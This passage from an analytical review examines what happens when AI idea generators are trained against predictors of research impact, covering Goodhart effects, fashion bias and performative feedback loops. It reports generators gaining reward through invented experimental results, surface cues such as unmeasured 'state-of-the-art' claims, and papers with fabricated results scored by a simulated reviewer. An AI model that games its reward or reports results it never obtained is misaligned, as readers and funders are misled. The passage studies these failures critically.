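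El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general versions of this result for errors that are independent of the goal. When the error and the goal both follow power laws, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, and the goal has the heavier tail, the measure predicts the goal very well among the highest scores. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among those scores, so stricter selection on the measure gives worse results on the goal.

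Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is not to select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between measure and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would allow choosing about the top half, and the 0.71 in the merit and fashion model would allow no selection at all. But the rule comes from cases where the goal has an upper limit. In one of their examples without such a limit, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million, although the rule would have put the danger at one in 256.

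In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that if the error's tail is heavy enough, candidates with extreme scores are no better on average than random ones. The merit in the table's third column approaches that result. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, stricter selection keeps improving the outcome. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, which is mildly reassuring, though they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. Dependence can make the outcome worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the largest errors occur on the worst candidates, and average quality falls to its minimum as the score rises.

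Kwa and colleagues note that, in training, a score with an upper limit prevents the failure they describe. Scientific Judge's reward has such a limit, because an idea can at most win all of its comparisons. The limit doesn't help someone who picks the top-scoring idea, because squeezing scores into a fixed range doesn't change their order.

For research, nobody knows which tail is heavier. The distribution of citations can't show this, because a paper may collect thousands of citations for its merit or because its topic is fashionable. If merit has the heavier tail, ambitious searching is worth a lot. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020) by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied a similar choice for product tests at technology firms. According to *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), the 2020 paper found that firms should run many small tests instead of a few very precise ones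 when the quality of innovations is heavy-tailed.

### The case for moderate optimization

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) argues that optimizing a measure, however weakly, makes the optimizer more likely to miss its target. In the merit and fashion model, this is true only if the target is the merit that a naive reader would infer from the score. The highest-scoring of 100 ideas has an average of 1.77 points of merit, not the 3.55 that reader would infer, but an idea picked at random would average zero. A funder who knows the variances can correct the overestimate by halving every score, and will still choose the same idea.

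The predictor saves a lot of work compared with measuring merit directly. To get an average merit of 1.77 without it, someone would have to carry out 16 random ideas, measure their merit perfectly and keep the best. At the 103 hours per project that Si and colleagues recorded, that is about 1,650 hours of work. The score can also help researchers draw up a shortlist. If tests revealed merit exactly, testing the ten highest-scoring ideas out of 100 and keeping the best would yield about 2.4 points of merit out of a possible 2.51.

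Current forecasts are roughly this good for at least some labels. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes in score, though their correlation with research value is unknown. The alternative is also imperfect, as the disagreements between NeurIPS committees showed, so a funder who refuses to use an imperfect score will still have to choose by some imperfect method.

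Most of the benefit also comes from the first 100 candidates. Increasing the number to 10,000 raises the winner's merit only from 1.77 to 2.72 in the bell-curve model. If fashion has the heavy tail, average merit is highest at a score of around 3, and about one candidate in 60 scores above that. Choosing the best of a few dozen ideas would therefore work reasonably well in all three versions of the model, while the result of choosing from many thousands depends on which tail is heavier.

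The argument is weaker for training a generator, because it is hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold score to compare with the proxy. A laboratory that trains a generator on predicted citations would see them keep rising even after the ideas started to get worse.

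## What happens when idea generators are trained to please a predictor?

Training a generator on a predictor's scores produces ideas that other language models prefer. It is mostly unknown whether those ideas would also make better research, because hardly anyone has carried them out.

### Training on predicted citations

Tong and colleagues' generator, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. In training, it writes eight such proposals for each of 4,000 papers from January to July 2025. Scientific Judge compares the eight in pairs, and each proposal's reward is its win rate against the other seven. That takes 28 comparisons per paper, or 112,000 for one pass through the papers. The number of comparisons is a good reason to use the small 4B judge, even for a generator with 30 billion parameters.

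Each test of the trained generator uses 200 papers. For each paper, the trained generator and its untrained version both propose an idea, and three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote on which is better. The table shows how often the trained version won.

| Generator | Judge used as reward model | Papers from January–July | Papers from August–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
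| 30B | Untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B | Trained on citations | 76.5% | 76.0% |

The second row shows that training the judge on citations accounted for less than half of the gain. A generator rewarded by an untrained judge won 73.0% of the time, 23 points above an even split. Citation training added 8.5 points, or 27% of the total gain of 31.5. The share is 38% for the later papers. A win rate gets harder to raise as it nears 100%, and measuring the gains in log-odds to allow for this raises the shares to 33% and 45%. When both sets of papers are pooled, the difference between the judges is unlikely to be due to chance in which papers were chosen, but another training run might give a different figure.

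The untrained judge may have been useful because it could already predict citations to some extent. In the later version of the paper, the judge picked the more-cited paper in both orders for 58.1% of pairs, where guessing would score 25%. The generator may also have learned to write in a way that language models in general rate highly. The test can't separate these explanations, because all the voters are language models.

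A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning ideas are. A generator whose ideas were always slightly better would win every time.

Tong and colleagues also compared the 30B generator with the three voting models. Training raised its win rate from 37.5% to 61.0% against GPT-5.2, from 33.0% to 58.5% against GLM-5, and from 20.5% to 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. Any tendency of the voters to favour their own writing would have counted against Scientific Thinker, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

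### How much depends on the evaluator

Kale and colleagues also train a generator in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They first teach an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate about 35,000 ideas extracted from real papers, each paired with its research goal. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using their citation model as the reward model. The reward rises in steps of 1.25, from 0 for the lowest of the citation model's five classes to 5 for the highest.

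The generator writes four ideas for each goal and learns nothing if the reward model puts all four in the same class. An improvement that is too small to change an idea's class therefore brings no extra reward. Kale and colleagues trained the two models on separate sets of papers to make it harder for the generator to gain reward from papers the reward model had memorised.

Three OpenAI models then compared each of 7,472 generated ideas with the idea in a real paper that had the same goal. They were instructed to call an idea impactful only if its expected contribution was at least comparable to the real paper's, and to reject it if in doubt. The table shows the share of ideas that each evaluator called impactful.

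| Evaluator | Original model | After imitating papers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| **Majority vote** | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the ideas written after reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single evaluator. GPT-5.1, the strictest, accepted almost six times as many of them as it did from the original model. The imitation stage had less consistent results, raising the acceptance rate by about seven percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator but lowering it by about five with GPT-4o.

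The majority figure of 51.66% mostly reflects GPT-4o's verdicts, so it is weak evidence that about half of the ideas are as good as published research. GPT-4.1 accepted most of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 rejected most of them, so GPT-4o usually had the deciding vote. The majority rates are all within about two points of GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o is also the oldest of the three models, and GPT-5.1, the newest, accepted only one idea in five.

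The evaluators also saw the real paper's citation class and had instructions to demand more of an idea if that class was high. Their verdicts therefore reflect the citation record as well as the content of the two ideas.

Kale and colleagues also report a weighted score of 0.763 points per idea for the trained generator, but this doesn't match their description of the scoring. By that description, a success earns one point if the real paper is in the lowest citation class, two points in the next class, and so on up to five. The generator has 3,860 successes by majority vote, and the two lowest classes contain only about 1,550 papers each. Even if its successes were against the least-cited papers possible, it would average at least 0.93 points per idea. The unweighted rates in the table are therefore safer to use.

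### Results that nobody measured

Kale and colleagues told the generator to leave out expected outcomes and avoid phrases such as "state-of-the-art". One of the five sample ideas they print from the trained generator breaks both rules. The goal was face anti-spoofing, which means telling a real face from a fake such as a photograph. The generator describes MAViT, a system nobody had built, and claims "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled examples than traditional methods need. It doesn't name the datasets. The ideas from the two earlier versions of the model make no claims about benchmarks.

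This could mean the generator learned a surface cue. Kale and colleagues tried to remove results from the descriptions used to train the reward model, but some claims may have remained. If those claims appeared more often in highly cited papers, the reward model could have learned to score them highly. The generator could also have picked up the phrase while imitating papers, before reinforcement learning began. The other four samples from the trained generator contain no such claim, so this one example doesn't establish a trend. Counting the forbidden phrases in all the ideas from each version of the generator would show whether reinforcement learning made them more common.

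The five samples do suggest a broader change in style. After reinforcement learning, the ideas tend to contain more named modules and technical detail, which Kale and colleagues interpret as a move towards ideas that someone could implement. But some of the detail doesn't address the stated problem. In one sample, the goal is to detect cracks in road surfaces despite uneven brightness and cluttered backgrounds. The trained generator's idea includes a filter for the background, but it starts with a component for low-resolution images, which the goal doesn't mention.

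Scientific Thinker's ideas contain invented results too. In all three cases that Tong and colleagues print, both the trained and untrained generators report findings from experiments that never took place, so training can't be the original cause. The prompt asks for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and such abstracts usually report results.

In one case, the trained generator proposes rewarding a model for exploring answers it is uncertain about. The abstract claims that the method worked in mathematics, coding and scientific problem-solving, and that it made the model's answers less varied overall but its correct answers more varied. Both could be true if the wrong answers became much less varied, but the abstract doesn't include this explanation. All three evaluators preferred this idea to the untrained generator's. Gemini 3 Pro called it "better-branded", and the other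 two judged that it would be easier to adopt.

None of the evaluators' printed reasons in the three cases is about whether the proposed method would work. This is partly because the question in the prompt was which paper has the higher citation count, though Tong and colleagues describe the winning ideas as having higher potential impact.

Invented results make the reward easier to exploit, because the generator can claim a large improvement without running an experiment. Tong and colleagues could test for this by deleting every sentence about results and asking the evaluators to vote again.

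### Training against a simulated reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a generator of the same name to write papers with fabricated results. The generator receives a list of references with their abstracts and writes everything from the introduction to the conclusion. They openly fabricated the results to save the time real experiments would take, and the paper includes a warning that it does not advocate using language models to write papers.

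The reward model, CycleReviewer, learned from the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. It simulates several reviewers, starting with the harshest, and averages their scores. Its average error in predicting a paper's score is 26.89% smaller than an individual human reviewer's. Some of this advantage probably comes from averaging out individual opinions.

In each round of training, CycleResearcher writes three papers from the same references and CycleReviewer scores them. The training program then makes the highest-scoring paper more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one, using a method called SimPO. For each paper, SimPO takes the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), so that a paper's length doesn't affect the comparison. If w is this average for the better paper and l is the average for the worse one, the program minimises

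loss = −log σ(β(w − l) − γ)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the gap between the papers counts, and γ is the margin by which the better paper should lead. The review scores decide which papers form the pair but don't appear in the formula. A pair with scores of 5.4 and 5.3 therefore counts as much as one with scores of 7 and 3, although the first difference may be noise. To keep training stable, Weng and colleagues add a second term that directly rewards making the chosen papers more probable.

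Papers from the finished generator, CycleResearcher, scored 5.36 out of 10 in simulated review. Preprints (papers posted online before peer review) scored 5.24, and accepted papers scored 5.69. On this scale, 5 is borderline for rejection and 6 is close to acceptance. CycleResearcher's lead over the preprints is small, and it had a large advantage because it did not have to report results it had obtained, as human authors generally do. CycleReviewer can judge whether a result looks plausible and impressive, but not whether it is true.

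The fabrication also affects what the generator can learn. The three papers in each round share the same references, so they can differ in their ideas, their writing and their invented results. If CycleReviewer scores the paper with the best numbers highest, training will make such numbers more common, and scores could rise with no change in the quality of the ideas. Scoring the same papers with and without their results sections would show how much the invented results contribute to them.

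### Using forecasts in place of most experiments

A generator's reward can also be based partly on real results. Yang and colleagues actually run about a tenth of a research agent's experiments and use the results to correct the predictor's forecasts. The rewards for Scientific Thinker, CycleResearcher, and Kale and colleagues' generator involve no new experiments.

To change what the agent learns, such a correction must use the real runs to identify which kinds of experiment the predictor overrates. Suppose a predictor forecasts an average gain of 3 points for 100 experiments. The agent runs ten of them, whose forecasts also averaged 3, and measures an average gain of 2. Subtracting one point from every forecast would fix the average error, but it would not change training with GRPO, which rewards each answer for how far it beats the group's average.

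An agent that checks its proposals with real experiments may miss a rare problem at first, but is more likely to find it as training makes it more common. Suppose the agent discovers a type of experiment that the predictor always overrates, and uses it in 1% of its proposals. If it runs 20 randomly chosen proposals, the chance that at least one is of this type is about 18%. If training raises the type's share to 30%, the chance is over 99.9%. The agent therefore has to keep running experiments throughout training, because a correction based on early proposals could miss errors that become important later.

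### Why a second language model is a weak check

Evaluation is circular when the evaluator shares the preferences that training rewarded. CycleResearcher's score of 5.36 is an extreme example, because the simulated reviewer that assigned it also supplied the reward. Weng and colleagues also used human evaluators, but a person can't confirm that a method works by reading a paper with fabricated results either.

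Tong and colleagues use different models for the reward and the evaluation, which removes some of the circularity. If Scientific Thinker had merely exploited oddities of the 4B judge, three larger models from other developers would probably not have preferred its ideas so often. These three evaluators correspond to the gold model in the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues. Their approval went up, so training had apparently not gone far enough to make the ideas worse by their standards.

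But the evaluators received the same prompt as the reward model, and they may share its biases. Suppose training raises an idea's reward by 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from merit, 1.5 from features that most language models score higher, and 1 from quirks of this reward model. An evaluator without those quirks would still rate the idea 2 points higher, four times the gain in merit. Adding more language models to the vote would reduce the effect of their individual quirks but not of the biases they share.

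Tong and colleagues defend their evaluators by showing that the majority vote picks the more-cited paper in 84.4% of pairs on their citation benchmark. This is good evidence that the evaluators can forecast citations for published papers. But those papers were not written to score well with a language model, and they describe research that people had already done. The same evaluators could be much less accurate on ideas from a generator trained to get high ratings from them.

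Kale and colleagues separate evaluation from training more thoroughly. Their evaluators come from a different developer than the reward model, judge more than citations, and compare each generated idea with a real one. But the verdicts are still language models' opinions of untested ideas, and in *Ideation Arena* such opinions did not reliably match the votes of active researchers. Both groups acknowledge that their evaluations may not reflect the ideas' real impact or usefulness.

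### Comparing ideas with what happened later

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) judges generated ideas by what other scientists later did instead of by a language model's opinion. It gives a generator only the literature published before a cutoff date, matches the generator's ideas with real papers from the next 30 months, and scores each idea by the citations and conference acceptances of the papers it matches.

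The study compares two idea generators on ten topics in AI and machine learning, one that looks up relevant papers before it writes and one that doesn't. Ratings from a language model judge did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.584), but the system that looked up papers scored 2.5 times higher in HindSight. HindSight scores were negatively correlated with the judge's novelty ratings (−0.29). Jiang suggests that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research.

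That may be right, but the method probably produces some of the negative correlation. An unusual idea is less likely to resemble a paper published within 30 months, and if it doesn't, it will score low whether it is bad or neglected. Looking up recent papers may help a generator anticipate what other researchers are about to do, which would raise its score without making its ideas more useful. The citations also belong to papers that other people wrote, so they partly reflect how well those people carried out the work.

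A more direct test is to carry out the generated ideas, as Si and colleagues did in the study described in the first section. Reviewers expected the language model's ideas to be more effective than the human experts', but that lead disappeared once people had carried the ideas out. This shows that even experts can rank untested ideas differently from the finished work. Nobody had trained the language model to score well with a predictor of research value, so the study doesn't show what such training does.

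The table summarises which of these studies used real outcomes.

| Work | Source of the scores | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Language models | None for the generated ideas |
| Kale and colleagues | Language models | None for the generated ideas |
| Weng and colleagues | A simulated reviewer and human evaluators | None, because the results were fabricated |
| Yang and colleagues | Forecasts of experimental results, with corrections | Test scores for about a tenth of the experiments |
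| Jiang | Matches with later papers | Citations and acceptances of other people's papers |
| Si and colleagues | Expert reviewers | Finished projects based on the ideas |

A direct test of Scientific Thinker would be affordable if its advantage is as large as the language models' votes suggest. For each of 20 papers, researchers could carry out one idea from the trained generator and one from the untrained generator, and reviewers who don't know which is which would pick the better finished project. If the trained generator's ideas really win 81.5% of the time, this experiment would have about an 85% chance of finding a statistically significant advantage. It would require 40 projects, slightly fewer than the 43 that Si and colleagues paid for, and about 4,100 hours of work at their average of 103 hours per project.

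The true advantage after execution is probably smaller, because differences in how well people carry out the projects and disagreements between reviewers would both move the win rate towards 50%. If the win rate were 65%, the researchers would need about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, which would take about 17,500 hours.

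## Do impact predictors favour fashionable topics?

Predictors trained on citations probably favour fashionable topics, because papers on those topics tend to get more citations. None of the studies described so far measured how much of a predictor's accuracy comes from recognising the topic, so the size of the bias is unknown.

### From a growing topic to a high score

A paper's citations come from later papers, many of them on the same topic. A crowded topic therefore has more potential citers, but their citations are spread over more papers. Suppose every paper cites ten papers from the previous year on its own topic. A topic that produces 1,000 papers every year then averages ten citations per paper, and so does a topic that produces 100. But if the smaller topic grows from 100 papers to 300 the next year, the first 100 average 30 citations each. In this simple case, the average depends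 on how fast the topic is growing, not on its size.

A topic's volume and growth can differ a lot. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) ranks topics at five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025, with separate scores for volume and growth. Reinforcement learning has the top volume score of 1.00 but a growth score of zero, while "large language model" scores 0.69 for volume and 1.00 for growth. If citations followed the simple rule above, the average paper on language models would have received more of them than the average paper on reinforcement learning, even though there were more papers on reinforcement learning.

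A predictor can usually identify a paper's topic from the title and abstract. If papers on growing topics won most of the comparisons in its training data, scoring those topics higher will improve its forecasts even if it can't assess the quality of the research, so training will reinforce those higher scores.

Favouring fashionable topics is reasonable when a predictor is used to forecast citations. It becomes a bias when someone uses the score to measure research value. Even then, popularity is some evidence of value, because scientists may move to a topic after seeing a promising result there, and an improvement to a widely used method helps more people than an improvement to an obscure one.

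### What matching by field leaves in

Tong and colleagues paired papers by subcategory and date, so Scientific Judge can't improve its accuracy by learning that computer scientists cite more than mathematicians do. But one subcategory can contain both growing and shrinking topics.

One pair in the main test is made up of two physics papers from 2015, one about how pulses of terahertz radiation orient molecules and the other about algorithms that split a calculation between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. The judge correctly picks the second, and one reason it gives is that quantum computing "has seen explosive growth since 2015". Nobody could have known that in 2015, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge would have done when the papers were new.

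A predictor could achieve a respectable score on such pairs from topic alone. Suppose that differences between topics account for 20% of the variation in citations within a subcategory, measured on a logarithmic scale. A predictor that used only each topic's average would have a correlation of √0.2, or 0.45, with the outcome. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for peer review, it would get 65% of pairs right. Removing the close pairs, as Tong and colleagues do, would raise this score. The 20% is invented, but researchers could measure the real figure. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse and that finer ones might give better pairs.

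The judge's written reasoning often refers to popularity. In one comparison from January 2025, it chooses a report on training language models with reinforcement learning, which it calls "trending", over a paper on formally verified methods for learning trajectories, which it calls rigorous but specialised. Tong and colleagues approve, commenting that the judge tracked the community's interest "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". In another example, it favours Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models partly because of their "brand power". The judge can recognise a famous product in a title even though it doesn't see the authors' names.

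These passages illustrate the bias but don't prove that popularity caused the choices. Training rewarded only the final letter, so the stated reasons may not have decided the answer. Tong and colleagues also selected the examples. In one of them, the larger judge calls YOLOv11, a system for detecting objects in images, "highly trending" but picks a paper on a less popular topic. The YOLOv11 paper had more citations, so the judge would have been right if it had relied more on popularity.

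Language models can also favour certain topics without being trained on citations. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two general-purpose models score the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to those about surveys, patients and students. This might reflect real differences in quality. But the two models also differed systematically, with Gemma 3 27B, for example, giving relatively high scores to machine-learning research, so Thelwall concludes that at least one of them must be biased. The preferences don't seem to simply follow what is fashionable, so removing citations from the training data may replace one topic bias with another.

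### Novel work and short citation windows

A paper that opens a new topic has few potential citers at first. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan measured a paper's novelty by looking in its reference list for combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Among articles published in 2001, the highly novel ones were more likely than others to be in the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. Their citation counts also varied more.

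Two invented papers show how this affects a label. One, on a fashionable topic, collects 30 citations in its first year and fewer each year after that. The other is novel and collects two in its first year, then more each year until it reaches 25 a year. The last column applies Scientific Judge's rule for training pairs, which leaves out close results.

| Years since publication | Fashionable paper | Novel paper | Labelled as better |
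|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | Fashionable |
| 4 | 65 | 29 | Fashionable |
| 6 | 70 | 74 | Pair dropped |
| 10 | 74 | 174 | Novel |

For this pair, the one-year and four-year counts would both be misleading labels for training a predictor. Ajith and colleagues use one-year counts as labels in *PreScience*. Scientific Judge's test on papers from 2025 also relies on less than a year of citations, so a good score is evidence that it can forecast early attention.

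Dividing citations by a paper's age, as Kale and colleagues do in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, doesn't solve the problem. By their thresholds, the novel paper would be rated Low after one year, Medium after four and High after ten.

Labelling each paper ten years after publication would credit novel papers fairly. But a predictor trained that way in 2026 would learn only from papers published by 2016, before most research on large language models. It would be worse at forecasting next year's citations, though it could not have learned which topics are fashionable this year.

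### AI tools and the range of research

Some evidence links AI use to narrower research. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. Their study is about AI tools in general, including older methods such as support vector machines, and not about predictors of research value.

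Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI. They used a second model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which they interpret as a sign of crowding around popular problems.

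Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. They describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics studied, but only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so those papers alone can't have narrowed science as a whole by that much. They also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Fashion may not be the reason for the narrowing either. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI more in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's "inherent topicality" had almost no relation to AI use. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) fits the explanation that scientists follow data rather than fashion. After the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that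 already had one. Scientists moved towards these less-studied proteins once AlphaFold supplied the missing information. Hill and Stein have so far found no such shift in early-stage drug development.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers received 98.7% more citations per year than other papers. A predictor trained on citation records could learn to give a higher score to any proposal that uses AI. It would then favour questions with plenty of data, whether or not they were the most important.

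### When predictions create their own evidence

Once funders or research agents act on a predictor's scores, those scores can influence the citations later used to train the next predictor. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which a model's predictions change its environment, which then supplies the data for retraining. A predictor that only sorts old papers has no such effect on their citations.

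Suppose two topics, A and B, are equally valuable and have 500 papers each in year 1. Because of a fluke in its training data, a predictor expects papers on A to get 22% more citations than papers on B. Funders then divide the next year's 1,000 papers between the topics in proportion to each topic's current number of papers multiplied by its predicted citations per paper. Every new paper cites ten of the previous year's papers on its own topic, and the developers retrain the predictor each year.

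| Year | Papers on A | Papers on B | Citations per A paper | Citations per B paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 550 | 450 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 599 | 401 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 646 | 354 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 691 | 309 | 10.6 | 8.7 |

In year 2, the 550 papers on A make 5,500 citations to the 500 papers on A from year 1, so each year-1 paper receives 11. Year-1 papers on B receive nine each. The ratio is 1.22, as predicted, although the topics are equally valuable. Retraining therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, and effort keeps moving towards A. If the fluke had favoured B, the predictor would have been just as accurate and B would have grown instead.

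The result depends on how much effort follows the predictions. If the predictor guides only a tenth of the papers and the rest stay divided as before, there are 505 papers on A in year 2. Papers from year 1 then average 10.1 citations on A and 9.9 on B. Retraining removes most of the false preference, and the loop fades. If other scientists also rush towards whatever gets funded, the gap could widen. Nobody using the predictors described here appears to have measured how much effort shifts in response to them, so it is unclear whether the shift is large enough to sustain a loop.

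Perdomo and colleagues formalised this kind of problem in 2020 as performative prediction. Perdomo restates the framework in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). A distribution map, D(f), gives the data that result when people use predictor f. Predictor f is performatively stable if no other predictor has lower error on D(f). It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each predictor is tested on the data its own use produces.

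In the two-topic example, the predictor that favours A is stable because the citations it produces always confirm its forecast. A predictor that favours B, or one that treats the topics equally, would be stable too. Checking these predictors against new citations can't show which gives the best division of effort.

Perdomo also proves that a predictor can match the outcomes on average, even within every group of cases, while explaining none of the variation in them. For example, suppose a funder spends just enough on each project to make its chance of success equal to the forecast. A predictor that gives every project a 50% chance will be right on average, but its forecasts won't separate the successes from the failures. A predictor that gives every project a 100% chance will make no errors, and neither will one that gives every project a 0% chance, but only the first will lead to any discoveries.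 Perdomo's theorems cover predictions that change outcomes but not the cases themselves. A research predictor also changes which papers people write, so the theorems don't apply to it directly.

Language models could strengthen the loop by helping authors choose citations. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tests this by giving models real papers without status information and strictly limiting how many they could cite. Models from different developers favoured the same papers, but experts given the same choices did not show this pattern. The models' shared preference was predictable from the text alone, and even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. The study covers only one topic and doesn't measure what reaches publication. But if authors accept such suggestions, a predictor that uses titles and abstracts could learn the models' preferences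 in place of scientists' opinions.

### Can a predictor find neglected work?

Predictors could still be better than experts, who also follow fashions and may give too much weight to famous authors and institutions. A developer can try to train a predictor not to favour prestige. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) presents BA-Cite, a citation predictor trained to rely less on patterns from high-prestige settings. This can improve its forecasts for less prestigious papers, but if popular topics get more citations, an accurate forecast will still favour them.

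Kris Willis, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health, makes a stronger case for prediction in *Making Our Own Luck*, an article that the Good Science Project republished. The article starts with Katalin Karikó, who struggled for years to win grants for work on mRNA that later earned her a Nobel Prize. Willis and her collaborators wanted to find such breakthroughs sooner.

One study grouped about 18 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics and examined the history of 21 breakthroughs that had won major prizes. Each breakthrough began with a burst of papers on a new, fast-changing topic, and many of those papers quickly became influential. The study's signal of a coming breakthrough combines the share of a topic's papers that are new, the share that came from other topics, and the influence of each paper. The signal appeared on average five years before the discovery,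 and sometimes 30 years before a major prize.

The researchers then looked for the signal in data from 1994 to 1997, found 18 cases, and traced 17 to a breakthrough. The apparent exception was a group of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew after researchers linked it to serious cardiovascular complications. Willis told a reader that they also tested the method on data from 2014 to 2017, taking care to exclude later information. A signal in the 2016 data pointed to a technique for imaging blood vessels in the eye, and the technique's developers won a Lasker Award in 2023.

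Seventeen out of 18 is impressive, but the count depends partly on the researchers' own judgement, because not every breakthrough had won a prize. To show how much the signal adds, they would need to apply the same judgement to topics without it, some of which would probably also look like breakthroughs in hindsight.

The signal also detects popularity, though at an early stage. Willis gives the example of leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Researchers identified its gene in 1994, and the signal appeared in the 1996 data because many other scientists had already taken up the subject. That was 14 years before the Lasker Award of 2010, early enough that a funder could have acted on it. But the method can't help a scientist in Karikó's position until other people start to follow her work. DELPHI has the same limitation, although it aims to find hidden gems.

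A research administrator raised a related objection in the comments at the Good Science Project. Citation bursts, she argued, reward fields that already have enough well-funded people to produce one, so "merit" could become a faster form of patronage. Two of the signal's three parts are percentages, which gives small topics a better chance than raw counts would. But scientists still need money and positions before they can move to a new topic. Willis replied that probable breakthroughs should take up only a small part of a funder's budget, and that the rest must leave room for curiosity and chance. This would limit the harm from the bias, but it doesn't answer whether the signal has one. (Ways to reserve such room, including diversity rules and exploration quotas, belong with the other safeguards.)

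Another reader worried that people would manufacture the signal once funding depended on it. Willis answered that scientists would find it hard to produce enough papers and citations on their own to trigger it, and that people should still check the results. That makes deliberate fraud less likely, but thousands of scientists could still trigger the signal honestly by entering a topic because they expect funders to support it.

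### An experiment to separate popularity from merit

As a first check, researchers could sort existing papers into narrow topics and compare a predictor's accuracy on pairs from the same topic with its accuracy on pairs from different topics. They would also test a simple model that uses only each topic's growth rate. Ajith and colleagues already include a task that could help, in which models forecast the change in each topic's share of papers. If the simple model does almost as well as the predictor on pairs from different topics, and the predictor is close to guessing on pairs from the same topic, then most of the predictor's skill comes from topic popularity. A good score within topics would be more encouraging, though the predictor could still be responding to clear writing or bold claims.

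A check on existing citations can't show whether the predictor finds better research. Willis proposes a funding experiment. A funder would identify about 30 biomedical topics that showed the signal between 2018 and 2023, choose half at random, and support them for ten years at about $300 million a year. After five and ten years, researchers would compare the two halves. This would show whether extra funding helps topics that have the signal, but not whether those topics are better investments than others, because both halves have the signal. To test that, the funder would also have to support some topics without it.

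A direct test of a predictor would vary popularity and predicted score separately. Researchers could choose 40 ideas with high scores and 40 with low scores from popular topics, then do the same for unpopular topics. They would carry out all 160 ideas with equal budgets. Reviewers who don't know the scores would then judge the finished work, and other teams would check whether the results hold up. The test can't use citations to measure success, because they also reflect a topic's popularity.

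If the predictor's scores reflect merit, high-scoring ideas should turn out better than low-scoring ones within both popular and unpopular topics, whereas scores that reflect only popularity should make no difference among equally popular topics. Testing this by carrying out the ideas would take about 16,500 hours, at the 103 hours per project that Si and colleagues recorded. The test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between the outcomes of high-scoring and low-scoring ideas.

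The researchers could also use the same projects to test whether predictions create attention. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as a partial cause of the outcome and the use of a predictor as an intervention. That effect is hard to isolate in ordinary records because the score depends on the idea, so a successful idea with a high score might have succeeded anyway. To isolate it, the researchers could publish the scores for a random half of the projects and keep the others secret. If high-scoring projects collect more citations when their scores are public, but the work is no better, the predictor is causing some of the attention it predicts.

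## Do benchmark-trained predictors encourage benchmark chasing?

A predictor trained on benchmark gains learns to recommend whatever raised scores in its training data. Some of those gains came from chance, faults in the test or unfair comparisons rather than better methods, and the scores alone don't show which. Following the predictor can therefore lead to benchmark chasing, in which people or agents choose work because it raises a test score, whether or not it improves the underlying capability. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but there is good evidence about the faults that such a predictor would pick up from its training data.

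### Noise mistaken for improvement

Suppose a research agent tests several variants of a program on 1,000 validation questions and keeps the one that scores highest. The variants all have the same true accuracy, 80%, but each score has a standard error of 1.26 percentage points (100 × √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000)).

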